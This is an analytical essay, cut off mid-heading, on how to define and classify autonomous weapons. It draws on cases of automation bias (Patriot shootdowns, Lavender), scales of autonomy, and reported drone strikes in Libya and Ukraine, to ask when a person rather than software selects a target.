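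She or he could have known very little in that minute. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types in use worldwide, not the ones Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. Specialists knew before the war that the Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, and training exercises had shown that the friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly. The US Army didn't properly warn its crews about these weaknesses. It had become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced their training, and a Pentagon review found that it had taught them to trust the software. The British inquiry also listed the battery's separate operation, the state of the Tornado's own identification equipment, and the crew's orders among the causes.

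Bode and Watts discuss the shootdowns as cases of over-trust, which the training certainly encouraged, but a lack of information contributed at least as much to the failure. The screen showed no warning, though the word "bias" may suggest that the lieutenant ignored one. A more suspicious officer would have had to overrule the machine on a hunch, while apparently under missile attack.

The Tornado case is also stronger evidence about approval than about vetoes. Bode and Watts report that the US used the Patriot in automatic mode during the war, but according to the British account, the crew launched the missile. If the shot needed that launch decision, a person did intervene on this particular target, and two airmen still died. Bode and Watts say misclassification was again a major factor in the F-18 case, but they give much less detail about what the Patriot crew saw or decided.

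The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. The army called this rate unacceptable, though 11 engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. On 25 March a battery also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. After the war, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before firing. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the system for many years, wrote that this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation. Human intervention that takes long enough to be useful may take away the speed for which the army bought the weapon.

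In a later case from the same study, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The operator had about ten seconds to decide, had heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles, and couldn't reach his superiors to ask for permission. Bode and Watts think the battery was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If they are right, the operator made a mistake that the software would have avoided. They still object to the phrase "human error", because the system's design left him able to make only a snap decision.

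### When software only recommends

Decision-support systems fall outside the definition because they apply no force themselves. According to Sari, some of these systems leave the human a real choice, while others reduce the human decision to confirming what the software proposes. The worry about the search drone's bored operator also applies to office analysts who use the second kind.

The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after October 2023. According to the Lieber Institute, Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike, and the reported error rate was 10 per cent. These claims come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine in 2024.

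The Israeli military rejected the account that April. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its analysts had to examine every target independently. The two accounts conflict about what the software did, but less about the human check than it may seem, because an army can require independent examination while its staff, under pressure, ignore the rule.

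The time available makes the officers' account easy to believe. One person could get through 10,000 names in about 56 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, at half an hour each. If the error rate was 10 per cent, roughly 1,000 of those names would be wrong, and a working check should reject a good share of them. The number of names that analysts rejected would therefore be better evidence than either the rule or the testimony.

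The American military has faced similar doubts. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that senior officers approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two statements can both be true, since the official described current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But Lavender's operators were also in the loop when they spent 20 seconds on each name.

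The expert group's December 2025 draft asked states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide interfaces that operators can understand. These requests are sensible, but they applied only to autonomous weapons, so they would not have covered software like Lavender.

### Does control happen at the trigger?

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that it is a mistake to concentrate on the minutes before a strike, as the discussion so far has done. Ekelhof attended military targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners. In her account, Western armed forces exercise control throughout a long decision-making process, of which the attack is only one part.

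In NATO's procedure, each stage narrows the pool of possible targets, and staff also work out which weapon suits each target. According to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. On this view, people have exercised a great deal of control over the search drone before it takes off. They have decided to attack armoured vehicles, to look for them in the box, and to use a drone with four missiles. By comparison, a pilot who herself releases a bomb on a set of coordinates may know almost nothing about the building below.

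Ekelhof concludes that the debate should be about autonomous targeting rather than autonomous weapons. She thinks autonomous technology might increase human control by giving people a better view of the battlefield. But she also thinks careless use could lead to an unacceptable loss of control, and she doesn't claim that planning makes every weapon acceptable.

Bode and Watts disagree with Ekelhof about where control matters most, though they don't reply to her by name. They consider the interaction between person and machine at the point of use decisive, and say that control at earlier stages, such as research and development, can't replace it. That example is weaker against Ekelhof than it looks, because a targeting cell that studies a particular enemy brigade is much closer to the attack than an engineer in a laboratory. Still, the Tornado case supports them. Careful planning of the air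 defence didn't help the Tornado's crew, because the mistake concerned a single object on a screen, and only somebody looking at that object could have corrected it.

For the search drone, the answer depends on what the planners knew. If they had found six tanks in a quarry and sent the drone to destroy those six, they would have made the important decision in advance, and the lack of an operator at the trigger would matter less. When they know only that there may be tanks somewhere in the search area, planning cannot reveal the lorry on the farm track. How far instructions given before launch can make up for this depends on time as well as knowledge.

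Ekelhof's argument is therefore much more relevant to how much control people have than to whether they have intervened. Planning can be a very effective form of involvement, but if it counted as intervention, the search drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon once a competent staff had planned its mission.

Governments are similarly divided over what the rules should require. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. The United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which careful planning could satisfy more easily. Turkey accepted the expert group's final text in September on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations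 transcript.

Ekelhof's account becomes less reassuring as decision-support software spreads. She noted in 2018 that autonomous technology was entering the targeting process first through the intelligence branches, where she locates most of the human work. If software now proposes and ranks the targets, and staff confirm each step in seconds, people may have given up much of their control before anyone launches a drone.

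## Does autonomy come in degrees?

A search drone that its operator can stop seems less autonomous than one that nobody can stop. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to turn comparisons like this into scales of autonomy. These scales work fairly well for a single task, but a weapon performs many tasks at once, and it may do one entirely by itself and leave another entirely to a human operator.

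### Scales with a single number

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which sets out ten levels at which people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles. Later writers usually cite a condensed version, such as the one that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion. At level 10 the computer decides everything and acts without the human.

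These levels describe the decision to fire quite well. The locked drone, which waits for an approval code, is at level 5, and the drone that fires after thirty seconds unless its operator stops it is at level 6. A drone that nobody can stop is at a level from 7 to 10, depending on what it reports afterwards.

Other scales have fewer steps. Molina's *What Is an Intelligent System?* (2026) uses five: the system informs its user, recommends an action, acts once the user confirms, acts under supervision, or does the whole task alone. Carmakers use the six levels in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, which run from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver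 has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* describes the higher levels. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver is expected to respond when it requests help. At level 4 the car handles the driving even if the driver doesn't respond, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a human could.

"Level 3" therefore means three different things. On the ten-level scale the computer narrows the options to a few, on Molina's it waits for confirmation, and on the car scale it drives while a person stands by. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) says such mismatches led the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to abandon levels of autonomy in 2012.

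Another problem with the car scale is that its steps don't all measure the same thing. The step from 3 to 4 concerns the driver, but the step from 4 to 5 concerns the roads and weather. A driverless shuttle that works only on one campus is at level 4, while a car that can drive itself on every motorway in the country, but sometimes needs its driver, is only at level 3.

SAE assigns levels to the feature in use, which avoids the mistake of rating a whole vehicle when its features may be at different levels. It also defines the levels by the role the design gives a person, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. By the same reasoning, the locked drone would stay at level 5 if its operator approved every picture without looking.

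A single number for a whole weapon goes wrong much more badly. Suppose one version of the search drone flies itself, while a pilot finds and attacks every target without help from software. On the ten-level scale it is at 10 for flying and 1 for targeting. On another version, a pilot steers by hand, but the software attacks whatever matches the profile and nobody can stop it, so it is at 1 for flying and 10 for targeting. Both average 5.5, although only the second is an autonomous weapon. Taking the higher number instead gives 10 for both. (Averaging levels is dubious anyway, because nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10.)

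### Several dimensions

Scharre and Horowitz proposed replacing the single scale with three dimensions:

- The relationship between human and machine: whether the machine waits for a person, lets a person intervene, or runs with nobody able to intervene.
- The complexity of the machine, from a tripwire to software that learns.
- The function that the machine performs by itself.

They call these dimensions independent, meaning that a machine's place on one doesn't determine its place on another. Their example is a toaster and a landmine, which are equally simple and equally unattended but do very different things. In its 2015 statement to the UN talks, CNAS called a machine's function "undoubtedly the most important" of the three and recommended asking about human involvement separately for each task.

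Two more dimensions are useful for weapons, and the first is the variety of surroundings the machine can handle. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford describes a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, that rates machines on independence from people, complexity of mission and complexity of environment. Molina similarly counts a vehicle as more autonomous if it can manage both a clear motorway and a crowded city centre. For driverless cars, engineers specify the places, weather and traffic in which the system should work and call this its operational design domain.

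Autonomy also varies with the length of the unsupervised period, the time during which no person can watch and stop the weapon. Two drones could have the same software and the same lack of supervision, but one might search alone for ten minutes and the other for ten hours. The drone that searches for ten hours has more time to meet things its commander did not expect.

Ford suggests a chart that gives a weapon a separate level, from I to IV, for each of four stages: observing, orienting (making sense of the data), deciding and acting. This is clearly better than a single number, because a weapon can score high on observing and low on acting. But his levels combine human involvement with predictability. At level IV, nobody directs the machine's analysis and nobody can predict it. A search drone might attack anything hot and more than five metres long while out of radio contact. Nobody directs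 its analysis, but anyone can predict it by reading the rule, so the drone doesn't properly fit level IV. Rating human involvement and predictability separately avoids this problem.

### Two drones that cannot be ranked

Suppose an army owns three versions of the search drone. The lane drone flies up and down in fixed lanes, uses a simple heat rule and has no radio link. The supervised drone plans its own search and sends pictures to an operator, who has thirty seconds to stop each strike. The long-search drone has the same software as the supervised drone but has no radio link and stays up for six hours.

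All three select and engage targets after activation, so they don't differ in function. The table gives invented scores for each on the other four dimensions, from 1 (least autonomous) to 3.

| Dimension | Lane drone | Supervised drone | Long-search drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in a strike | nobody can intervene (3) | operator can stop it (2) | nobody can intervene (3) |
| Complexity of the software | fixed rule (1) | plans its search (2) | plans its search (2) |
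| Surroundings it can handle | empty desert (1) | desert, farmland and towns (3) | desert, farmland and towns (3) |
| Unsupervised period | two hours (2) | none while the link works (1) | six hours (3) |

One drone is clearly more autonomous than another if it scores at least as high in every row and higher in at least one. By this test, the long-search drone is more autonomous than both of the others. The lane drone scores higher than the supervised drone on human involvement and unsupervised time but lower on software and surroundings, so neither is more autonomous overall.

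Adding up the scores can break the tie, but the result depends on how much each row counts. If every row counts equally, the supervised drone leads by 8 to 7. If human involvement counts double, both drones have 10 points, and if it counts triple, the lane drone leads by 13 to 12. The choice of weights depends on what the person choosing them is worried about. An engineer impressed by clever software and a lawyer worried about the lack of a stop button would choose different weights without either being mistaken about the drones.

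A low score isn't always reassuring either. The lane drone scores 1 for surroundings because it works properly only over empty desert, but an officer could still send it over a town, where it would fire at buses. On this dimension, the less capable drone needs tighter limits on where people may use it.

### Measuring autonomy from the outside

Pittman found in his survey that most proposed measures of autonomy need information such as the machine's goals or internal states. An army that meets an unfamiliar drone can't read its design documents to get this information. Pittman also points out that a machine in use may be more or less autonomous than its designers stated, so he proposed estimating its level of autonomy only from what an observer can see it do.

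His method starts with a table of human actions. For a car, a left turn would be one entry, made up of a speed, a duration and an angle. Sensors record what the unknown machine does, and the software keeps the actions that appear in the table. It then treats the human actions and the observed actions as two strings, like words spelled with actions instead of letters, and calculates

L = ε(H, O)

where H is the human string, O is the observed one and ε is the edit distance between them. An edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one string into the other, such as adding, deleting or replacing an item. The greater the distance, the less the machine behaves like a person and the more autonomous Pittman takes it to be.

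Suppose a human pilot would turn left, fly straight, turn right and fly straight again. The unknown drone does the same, but flies straight for two extra steps at the end. If each added step counts as one change, the distance is 2. Pittman assigns scores below 2 to level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5 for scores from 5.0 to 5.9, so the drone would be at level 2. He treats the result as a minimum, because watching a machine can't reveal the most it could do.

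Pittman hasn't tested this theory. He acknowledges that the method depends on good sensors, that an adversary could distort its results by behaving misleadingly, and that it works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent. An edit distance can also grow for as long as the observer keeps watching, but the scores stop at 5.9, and he gives no rule for converting one into the other.

A more basic problem is that the measure scores how little a drone flies like a human, which isn't the same as how independent it is of human control. A drone trained on recordings of pilots might fly just like a pilot and get the lowest score with nobody in control. Saying that this drone is at least level 1 would be true but useless. A nervous pilot flying erratically by remote control could push a drone up to level 4, and that score would be wrong.

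For weapons, the method also leaves out what matters most, whether somebody sent a code, because an observer on the ground can't see that. The locked drone finds a vehicle, circles and fires, and the supervised drone may circle for its thirty seconds and fire too.

Counting interventions doesn't solve this, even for people with full access to the weapon. Pittman describes a measure by Meakin (2021) based on the share of changes in its surroundings that a system handles without its supervisor. Suppose the locked drone encounters 100 such changes during its search, and its operator steps in for only four of them, each time to approve a strike. Its share is 96 per cent, close to full independence, yet it couldn't have attacked anything without her. The measure counts approving a strike the same as any other intervention, such as telling the drone to fly lower.

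### Can the law draw a line across a spectrum?

If autonomy comes in degrees, any legal line between autonomous weapons and other weapons might seem arbitrary. Ford considers a yes-or-no definition too simplistic and gives the example of a machine programmed to choose between two predetermined targets. It is unclear whether this machine really selects a target, or whether it would if it chose among 500, and there is no obvious number at which selection begins.

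The usual answer is that the law often draws lines across continuous quantities. A country that sets its drink-driving limit at 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood needs a limit that drivers can know in advance and the police can check. That doesn't mean it considers a driver with 0.49 safe, and a limit of 0.4 or 0.6 could also have worked. An article in Just Security compares autonomous weapons to chemical and biological weapons, whose boundaries international bodies also had to define. Lundgren and Wood accept that any definition of a man-made object will be arbitrary at some point, and conclude that people should judge the definition by its usefulness. A geneticist may define a yellow Labrador by its genes, while a hunter may define it by its job of retrieving birds, and each definition is good for its purpose.

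This answer is convincing only for some kinds of line. The drink-driving limit works because the police can measure blood alcohol and because the danger rises with it. Overall autonomy has neither property. There is no agreed way to measure it, and the lane drone and the supervised drone show that we may not even be able to rank two weapons by it. A treaty that banned weapons "above level 4" would therefore be arbitrary in a much worse way than a speed limit. The American warning that levels may become obsolete is another reason to avoid them. But a limit on one dimension, such as no more than thirty minutes without supervision, could work much as a speed limit does, though some manufacturers would design drones to stay just under it.

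The working definition classes a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without a person having settled on the target, so the line doesn't depend on an amount of autonomy. Requiring a person's approval moves a weapon across the line, but giving people longer to veto an attack doesn't. Some borderline cases remain, including Ford's, but they depend on whether a person picked out the particular targets or only named a category, not on how many targets there are.

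### Adding terms to a basic definition

Lundgren and Wood want a broad definition for general purposes and narrower ones for specific purposes. Their base definition is the usual one, reworded to exclude living things and include broken weapons. People can then add terms for the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to and the class of target. Other terms can specify details such as whether the weapon moves, belongs to a swarm or attacks by jamming.

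They suggest taking the functions from the American military's sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They are much less troubled by a weapon that tracks something a person has identified than by one that finds the target itself and hands the tracking to a person. They separate weapons against people from weapons against objects because machines are generally more reliable at recognising a type of vehicle than at judging whether a person is a combatant. In this scheme, the lane drone might be an anti-materiel weapon (one that targets objects) with full autonomy in finding, targeting and engaging.

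The scheme makes drafters state which weapons they mean, so two delegations that disagree about "autonomous weapons" might discover that they agree about unsupervised weapons that target people. But the template has two weaknesses. First, it has one slot for the level, "n", followed by a list of functions, so it has no obvious place for a drone that finds vehicles by itself but waits for approval before firing. A separate level for each function would fix this. Second, Lundgren and Wood ask drafters to explain their levels after the definition, which leaves the problem of mismatched scales to them.

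The other, more serious weakness is that the version with functions replaces the words "identify, select, and engage" with the drafter's own list. If that list contained only "track", a weapon that can't choose or attack anything by itself would count as an "autonomous weapon system". The refinement can thus widen the base definition when it should narrow it. Drafters should keep the three original verbs and add the other functions to them.

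Lundgren and Wood also ask people who write definitions to be open about their political aims. That is good advice for scholars, but a delegation trying to protect its country's missiles has little reason to follow it.

### Updating the Pentagon's categories

The Pentagon already uses a short scale that classes weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous. In August 2026, while the department was reviewing its directive, Just Security argued for keeping these categories and clarifying how they apply.

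One request concerns the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. The Pentagon gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example, which suggests that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad, but it doesn't state how tightly an operator must define the group. The problem gets harder when the targets move, as with the six vehicles that leave the quarry. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm that arrives twenty minutes after aircraft spotted a tank formation, when the tanks have already scattered. If the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, they are starting to act as autonomous weapons while still being classed as semi-autonomous.

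The other request concerns AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Just Security finds it unclear where these systems fit in the Pentagon's scheme, and suggests that autonomy may eventually belong to a network of connected machines rather than to any single weapon.

Suppose a program at headquarters studies drone footage, picks a lorry and sends its coordinates to a missile, which flies there and explodes, all without anyone's approval. Neither part looks like an autonomous weapon on its own, even though no person chose the lorry. The missile looks no more autonomous than a guided bomb, because it only goes where the program sends it, and the program looks like decision-support software, because it carries no explosives. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz sensibly defined a weapon system to include the sensors, communications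 links and targeting process needed for an attack, even if these are spread over several platforms. By that definition, the program and the missile together are an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could settle the matter by stating that its categories apply to the whole chain from sensor to strike.

### When to use a threshold and when a profile

A treaty needs a threshold so that governments know which weapons it covers. The Pentagon needs one to decide which weapons go to its senior officials for review. These are yes-or-no decisions, and a long description of the lane drone's strengths and weaknesses wouldn't settle them.

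Once we know a weapon is autonomous, a profile is more useful than the label. An officer choosing which of the three drones to send over farmland can't use the label to decide, since all three are autonomous weapons. She needs to know that the lane drone can't handle farmland and that nobody can call it back. Test engineers need the same details to decide which conditions to test, and lawyers need them to decide which limits to impose.

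Rules can also set a separate threshold on each dimension. One rule might limit the flying time of any weapon that nobody can stop, which would restrict the lane drone and the long-search drone. Another might bar weapons from surroundings where they haven't passed their tests, which would confine the lane drone to the desert. A rule based on the total score would instead restrict the supervised drone (8 points) more tightly than the lane drone (7 points), even though the supervised drone is the only one of the three that a person can stop.

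## Which weapons already in use are autonomous?

The Phalanx gun, which protects warships, and the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, both meet the working definition of an autonomous weapon. Armed forces have owned both for decades. A missile that flies to a target its pilot chose does not meet the definition. Newer drones are harder to classify, mainly because outsiders rarely know what a drone's software did in a particular attack.

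### Phalanx and Harpy

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles and aircraft approaching its ship. It entered service in 1980, and Sari notes that more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. In automatic mode it searches the sky, detects and tracks objects, identifies threats, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without input from its operator. The crew decides beforehand when to switch this mode on and what kind of approaching object counts as a threat. The public evidence is about as strong as for any weapon, because the US Navy publishes a description of the gun and many navies have used it for years.

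The gun's task is much easier than the search drone's. The gun doesn't travel to look for targets, and few civilian objects approach a warship the way a missile does. Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed existing weapons in 2017 and found that most of those able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive weapons like the gun. A person supervised them, and militaries meant them to fire unaided only when an attack came too fast for people to respond.

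Loitering munitions were the only type of offensive weapon in the survey known to have this ability. One of them, the Harpy, is the real weapon most like the search drone. People choose its search area, flight time and target category (enemy radars). The Harpy then finds a matching signal and dives onto the radar emitting it, without anyone having selected that particular radar.

Public descriptions of the Harpy's design agree with one another, but there is much less evidence about individual attacks. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo on the country, was more than 80 per cent confident, based on pictures of wreckage, that a Harpy had reached the government side in 2020. Such pictures can show which weapon arrived, but not which radar it was searching for or whether its operators already knew where that radar was.

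### Weapons that attack what a person has chosen

Suppose a pilot sees an enemy ship and fires a guided missile at it. The missile steers itself without further help and may correct its aim several times before it hits, but the pilot chose the target before launch. Armed forces have used such missiles in large numbers for decades, so there is little doubt about how they work.

Many drones in Ukraine now attack in a similar way. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that operators often lose contact with a drone just before it strikes. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, both sides therefore routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator selects a target and software steers the drone for the final seconds.

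Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting, describes one such attack. A surveillance drone spotted a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, a village in the Kharkiv region. Jamming stopped two ordinary attack drones. A Ukrainian operator known as Lipa then flew in a Bumblebee, a drone with AI guidance, selected the target and pressed a button to hand over control. He lost contact with the drone as it approached, but it kept adjusting its course and speed and hit the target, while another drone filmed the explosion. Nobody established whether the strike hit any soldiers. Lipa had chosen the target while he could still see it, so the software did not make that choice even though the link was lost.

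McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and then hit a Russian tank, again a target that a person had selected. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to sites near Russian air bases and attacked the aircraft parked there. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that, according to Ukraine's Security Service, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads went off once they had reached and identified a designated target. This resembles the order to destroy six particular vehicles in a quarry, provided the planners had chosen specific aircraft and not just told the drones to look for bombers.

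The evidence for the general practice is good, since operators, officials and manufacturers all describe it, and some attacks are on film. The evidence for any single attack is weaker, because most accounts come from one side of the war or from companies that sell drones.

Official assurances can also be ambiguous. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to detect a moving vehicle, lock on to it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology. But that is also true of the officer who launches the search drone, and she doesn't know which vehicle it will strike. It is unclear from the statement whether the pilot points out the vehicle before the software locks on, as with Lipa's Bumblebee, or only switches the system on and lets the software find the vehicle, as with the search drone.

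### Does a landmine select its target?

People decide beforehand where to lay a pressure mine and how much weight will set it off. The disagreement is about whether the mine "selects" anything, not about how it works.

A mine with a threshold of 10 kilograms stays inert under a 6-kilogram fox but explodes under a soldier, which counts against Sari's view that a mine only reacts. The search drone makes the same kind of comparison, though a far more discriminating one, when it passes over a tractor and fires at a tank. The drone can also compare two vehicles in view together, which a mine can't do. But it would still select its target if there were only one vehicle on the farm track, so this ability can't be what distinguishes selecting a target from only reacting.

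Mines therefore seem to fit the wording of the working definition. They are left out for the practical reason that they already have their own protocol. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy doesn't apply to them either. A mine that a soldier sets off by hand when an enemy comes near doesn't seem to fit the definition, because the soldier has chosen the target.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

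The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a UN panel reported that Turkish-backed forces of Libya's Government of National Accord had used new weapons against the commander Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. The claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people in Libya is based on two sentences in that report.

The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or" by lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. It also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

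The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked the convoys. It could have been a larger drone such as the Bayraktar TB-2, which people fly by remote control. In its next paragraph, the panel wrote that combat drones *and* autonomous weapons continually harassed the retreating units, so it evidently believed that soldiers had used both. But it didn't describe any attack in which a Kargu-2 found its own target.

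The panel's sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, not how their crews used them. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually. A drone sent to strike a truck its operator had chosen would also need no data link, although the word "find" suggests a search. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel didn't state for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

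The panel gave no date for the drone attacks. People usually place them in March 2020 because the government announced its offensive on the 27th of that month. In its list of embargo violations, the panel gave 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2. For this part of the report, it relied on confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published studies, its own analysis and commentary on social media, but it didn't specify which of these supported the sentences about drones.

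STM's statements don't settle the matter either. According to The Independent, the company had described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. After the UN report appeared, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, Shephard Media reported (*Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, 2021). Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy in advertisements and to play it down in a scandal, so neither statement is strong evidence on its own.

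The panel's report is therefore reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but poor evidence that one chose a target there, because the panel did not publish which mode the crew had set or whether anyone had designated the vehicle as a target.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented recent case is a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small drones flew towards a petrol station without transmitting any radio signals. One hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic experts concluded that no person was controlling the drone. They think operators programmed it to fly to the station, where its software would select the final target, probably propane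 tanks.

The recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The missing antennas are weak evidence of autonomy because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a drone without one could be following a preprogrammed route. The contents of the onboard computer are better evidence. They were unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing what the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

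The evidence still has gaps. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode, but the published article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The specialists who read the code work for a country at war with Russia. And because the drone missed, we can only infer from its software and course that it was heading for the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. In Rzeczpospolita's account, she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed. That caution seems right, though the case is still much stronger than the Libyan one because specialists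 examined the software.

The miss also complicates the lesson people draw from the strike. People sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and it crashed into a building on the way. As far as anyone knows, the software didn't mistake a student for a propane tank, so a remotely piloted drone could have killed the same three people.

### Other reported cases

Ukrainian intelligence has also examined the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in early 2025. McAuliffe calls it fully autonomous because it carries software for choosing targets and the versions from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. If the Ukrainian analysis is accurate, this is good evidence of what the drone was built to do, but it doesn't include a strike in which investigators could trace the choice of target to the software.

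Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was also testing weapons in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these tests, and McAuliffe adds that the drone being tested was not in mass production.

Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that in an earlier experiment near Bakhmut, drones lost contact with their operator on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's version of the story, people later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. If this is true, autonomous drones killed people well before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. But nobody could watch the attacks without a link, and artillery or a piloted drone may have caused the destruction. The dates in the account also don't quite match, since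 it places the experiment about two years before June 2026 but during Ukraine's counter-offensive, which took place in 2023. McAuliffe also doubts the claim because some reports describe the drones as pre-programmed.

### How three definitions classify these weapons

The table applies three definitions to the weapons described so far. The American column uses the Department of Defense's 2023 wording, which the White House had ordered the department to update by early September 2026. The second column uses the expert group's September 2026 characterization. The last represents definitions such as Britain's from 2017 and China's from 2018, which required a machine to understand its commander's intent or to learn while in use.

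| Weapon | US definition | 2026 characterization | Understanding or learning required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | autonomous (operator-supervised) | covered | not autonomous |
| Harpy searching for radars | autonomous | covered | not autonomous |
| Guided missile fired at one chosen target | semi-autonomous | not covered | not autonomous |
| Pressure mine | fits the wording, but the directive excludes mines | disputed | not autonomous |
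| Kargu-2 in Libya | autonomous if it could find targets unaided | covered on the same condition | not autonomous |
| Drone finishing an attack on an operator's target | semi-autonomous | not covered | not autonomous |
| V2U | autonomous if the Ukrainian analysis is right | covered on the same condition | not autonomous |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | probably autonomous | probably covered | not autonomous |

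Every weapon fails the last test. The Phalanx and the Harpy compare signals with stored criteria, and neither could recognise that an attack had lost its purpose. The newer drones rely on machine learning, but their makers trained them before launch. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist in Kharkiv, described the Zaporizhzhia drone as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track certain objects. That is quite different from a weapon that changes its own behaviour in service. The reported features of another captured Russian drone, the MS001, include thermal imaging and coordination with other drones. They don't require it to understand anything, although a Ukrainian general wrote that "it thinks".

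The Phalanx used to be a disputed case. Britain argued in 2018 that a controller sets the gun's parameters, but that argument no longer works because the 2026 characterization covers weapons whose target characteristics people have set. Israel welcomed a reference to "lethal force" in one draft, according to a United Nations transcript. An owner would struggle to argue that the Phalanx isn't lethal because it is for shooting down missiles, since it can also fire at aircraft with people on board, and the chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system is capable of.

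The text can cover the Phalanx gun without making it unlawful for navies to use. On the final evening, Turkey stated its understanding that the accompanying rules allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised, according to the United Nations transcript.

The guided missile and Lipa's Bumblebee don't meet the first two definitions because a person chose the target. For the Bumblebee, this is true only if its software has no mode for finding targets itself. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that finishes attacks for its operator may have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that finds its own targets. A software update that let the Bumblebee search for targets by itself would make it an autonomous weapon under the working definition.

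The definitions disagree about the mine because they use the verb "select" without saying how much choosing it requires. The American and UN definitions agree about the Kargu-2 and the V2U. The table's entries for these two weapons are conditional because facts about their software are missing, and better evidence would settle both.

### Was the target the petrol station or the tank?

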